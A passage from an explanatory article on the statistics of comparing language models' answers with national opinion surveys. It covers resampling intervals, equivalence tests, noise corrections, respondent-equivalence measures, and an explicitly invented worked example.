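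√(0.010² + 0.010² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.010²) ≈ 0.006

If the researchers had used separate resamples for each model, they would have got 0.014. For the same reason, two models can differ significantly even when their separate intervals overlap. If both models received the same prompts, the resampling should also draw the same prompts for both.

An interval that includes zero doesn't show that two models are equally good. To show that they are, Hou and Wang recommend choosing in advance the largest difference that counts as negligible, then checking that the whole interval lies within that limit in both directions. At the usual 5% level, this test uses a 90% interval. With a limit of 0.02, an interval from −0.006 to 0.014 shows that the difference is negligible. An interval from −0.010 to 0.026 includes zero but extends past the limit, so it doesn't show either that the models differ or that the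 difference is negligible.

Ranks need intervals too. One option is to rank the models in every resample and report how often each comes first. But if two models are equally good and one leads by luck, every resample is drawn from the data that produced that lead, so the lead will look more stable than it is.

Counting the models that are clearly better or worse than a given model is a more reliable way to rank it. If 3 of 45 models are clearly closer to the country than model X and 30 are clearly further away, X ranks somewhere between 4th and 15th. Because this takes 44 comparisons, about two would reach the 5% level by chance even if all the models were equal. Dividing the 5% by 44 corrects for this but widens the range of ranks.

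The same approach works for finding the country closest to a model. Each country has its own respondents, so each needs its own resamples.

### Errors that resampling can't find

*Aligned but Flattened*, a 2026 paper on cultural alignment and diversity, uses wave 7 and acknowledges that the data may be dated. It adds that concerns about the data's age and representativeness "reflect systemic challenges within the field". That is fair, but it doesn't show how much the results would change with other data.

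Researchers can get some idea of this by rescoring the same model answers against the previous wave, against another organisation's survey, and without questions that have doubtful translations or fail invariance tests. Different surveys share only some of their questions, so researchers first have to recalculate the main score on the shared questions. Otherwise a change of questions could look like a difference between surveys.

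The results should appear in a separate table, not merged with the sampling interval. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would include the right value in about 95% of repeated samples. Nobody chose the available waves and surveys at random, so the range of results across them has no such probability. That range is also likely to be too narrow, because it doesn't reflect errors that the surveys share. Averaging the results wouldn't remove those errors either.

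Waves can also differ because opinion really changed, so a second survey from around the same year is a better test of survey error than an older wave. The older wave is more useful for checking whether the conclusion depends on the date.

### When a correction makes things worse

Subtracting the noise floor from a score and dividing a correlation by its ceiling are both meant to remove noise. These corrections make little difference with large national samples. They matter more for small groups, but they are also least trustworthy there.

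Suppose a model misses the result for a group of 50 people by 8 percentage points on an evenly split yes/no question. On average, sampling error adds its variance to the squared miss, so that variance can be subtracted. The variance here is 50 squared points, so the corrected miss is √(64 − 50), or 3.7 points. But if clustering and weights give the group a design effect of 1.3, the variance is 65 and the corrected square is −1, which is impossible for a real squared error. The correction therefore depends on the design effect, which nobody can check precisely.

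Correlations have the same problem. For 50 respondents per country and countries that differ little, the earlier table lists a reliability of 0.34 and a ceiling of 0.58. Dividing a measured correlation of 0.45 by that ceiling gives a corrected value of 0.78. If the true reliability is 0.50, the corrected value should be 0.64, and if it is 0.20, the correction gives 1.01, which is impossible for a correlation. The correction also widens the margin of error. With 20 countries, the 95% interval around 0.45 runs from about 0.01 to 0.74, and dividing by 0.58 raises the upper end to 1.28.

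Correcting for reliability removes only the effect of random error, even when the reliability is well estimated. The correction also overstates the correlation for a model that has memorised the published results, because the survey's noise never lowered that correlation. Papers should therefore always report the uncorrected score with its floor or ceiling, and treat any corrected score as an extra.

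Lin, Wang and Iyengar (2025), in *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves*, allow for sampling error with worst-case distances rather than a subtraction. For each question, they work out which population answers are compatible with the human sample and record the largest distance between any of those and the model's answers. Then they look at how these distances are spread over all the questions.

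In the simplest version of the method, the range of compatible answers has only a 50% chance of containing the true ones. To compensate, the method uses the 90th percentile of the worst-case distances to state a distance that the model stays within on 80% of questions. Lin and colleagues used the method to compare four models on WorldValuesBench.

This method can't produce a negative distance, but its error bound is much larger than the typical error. With 830 respondents and four answer options, the bound allows the true shares to differ from the measured ones by up to about 0.07 in total variation distance, while the typical error is about 0.02. The bound also covers only sampling error.

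### How many respondents is a model worth?

A distance of 0.20 means little to most readers. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) proposes a more intuitive measure.

A model can simulate as many survey respondents as anyone wants, which makes the margin of error tiny, but that margin measures uncertainty about the model's answers rather than the public's. In Hou and Wang's example, 45% of people would say yes to a question and the model answers yes 50% of the time. A standard 95% interval contains the true 45% in 81.4% of attempts with 100 simulated answers, but in only 10.9% with 1,000.

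Huang and colleagues look for the largest number of simulated answers that still gives reliable intervals. They take questions with known human results, build an interval from the model's first k answers to each, and count how often the human average falls outside the interval. They choose the largest k for which this happens on no more than 2.5% of the questions, both at that k and at every smaller k.

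The limit is 2.5% instead of 5% because the human average is an estimate. When an interval misses the true value, sampling error moves the human average toward the interval about half the time, and the miss may then go unnoticed. The real rate of misses could therefore be up to twice the observed rate.

Because a biased model could fail at every k, they also widen the intervals as if the model's answers had twice their actual variance, then halve k at the end. The result is the number of real respondents the model is equivalent to. The model is like a room of that many people, one of whom answers each time. Asking a million questions would show very precisely what those people think, but they would still be a small sample of the country.

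They tested eight models on 385 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, each with at least 400 human answers. GPT-4o was worth the most, about 58 human respondents. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models had to imitate pupils' right and wrong answers, every model was worth around 20 respondents or fewer.

The 58 is less impressive than it sounds, because it depends on the type of interval. Huang and colleagues used a cautious formula that is valid for any sample size:

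margin = s √(2C ln(4/α) / k) + 7CM ln(4/α) / (3(k − 1))

Here s is the standard deviation of the model's answers, C = 2 is the widening factor, α = 0.05, and M = 2 is the length of the answer scale, from −1 to 1. A worth of 58 means that k was 116. If s is 0.6, the margin is 0.23 + 0.36 = 0.59, or nearly a third of the scale in each direction. With the same standard deviation, a real sample of 58 people would have an ordinary margin of 0.15, and a sample of about four would have one of 0.59. The figure of 58 is useful for comparing models tested in the same way, but it doesn't mean that GPT-4o predicts American opinion as well as a poll of 58 people.

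The method also assumes that new questions come from the same pool as the test questions. A number based on American questions about science and health may not apply to Jordanian questions about religion. Even within the pool, the guarantee holds only on average. Hou and Wang show that intervals that contain the truth 95% of the time overall can do so 99% of the time on nine tenths of the questions and only 59% of the time on the rest. Of the 27 empirical reports in their review, only two tested whether intervals contained the human result at the stated rate, and one of them was this study.

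For cross-national work, researchers would have to calculate a separate number for each country and, ideally, each topic.

### An invented example

Suppose a paper compares two models with Country Z, using made-up numbers for illustration here. The baseline is wave 7 of the WVS, with 1,200 interviews in 120 neighbourhoods between March and May 2018. The researchers use the 45 questions that also appear in wave 6 and in another organisation's 2019 survey. They apply the design and adjustment weights and give both models the same 20 prompts, 25 times each.

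Model A's average total variation distance is 0.210, with a 95% interval from 0.196 to 0.224. Model B's is 0.232, with an interval from 0.217 to 0.247. The noise floor is 0.022, so both models are far from perfect. The researchers scored both models against the same 2,000 resamples. The difference between their distances is 0.022, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.038, which excludes zero even though the models' separate intervals overlap. Model A had the smaller distance in 1,993 of the resamples.

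They then score the same answers against the other baselines:

| Baseline | Model A | Model B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 7 (2018) | 0.210 | 0.232 | 0.022 |
| Wave 7 without six doubtful questions | 0.201 | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| Another organisation's survey (2019) | 0.224 | 0.241 | 0.017 |
| Wave 6 (2012) | 0.236 | 0.229 | −0.007 |

Model A's distance ranges from 0.201 to 0.236 across these baselines, and across the two waves alone from 0.210 to 0.236. The wave 6 figure lies outside the sampling interval. The 2019 survey supports the main result, which makes it less likely that the order of the models comes from one organisation's methods. Wave 6 reverses the order, though the gap is small and would need an interval of its own. The paper could then write:

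> Across 45 questions, model A's answers were closer than model B's to those that adults in Country Z gave in spring 2018. The difference in average total variation distance was 0.022 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.038). Model A's answers were also closer to those from a separate 2019 survey, but not to those from 2012.

The researchers could not claim that model A is better aligned with Country Z today. If opinion has kept moving in the same direction since 2018, model A's lead may have grown, but they have no later interviews to check this. They also could not rule out an error shared by the 2018 and 2019 surveys, such as both leaving out the same dangerous region.
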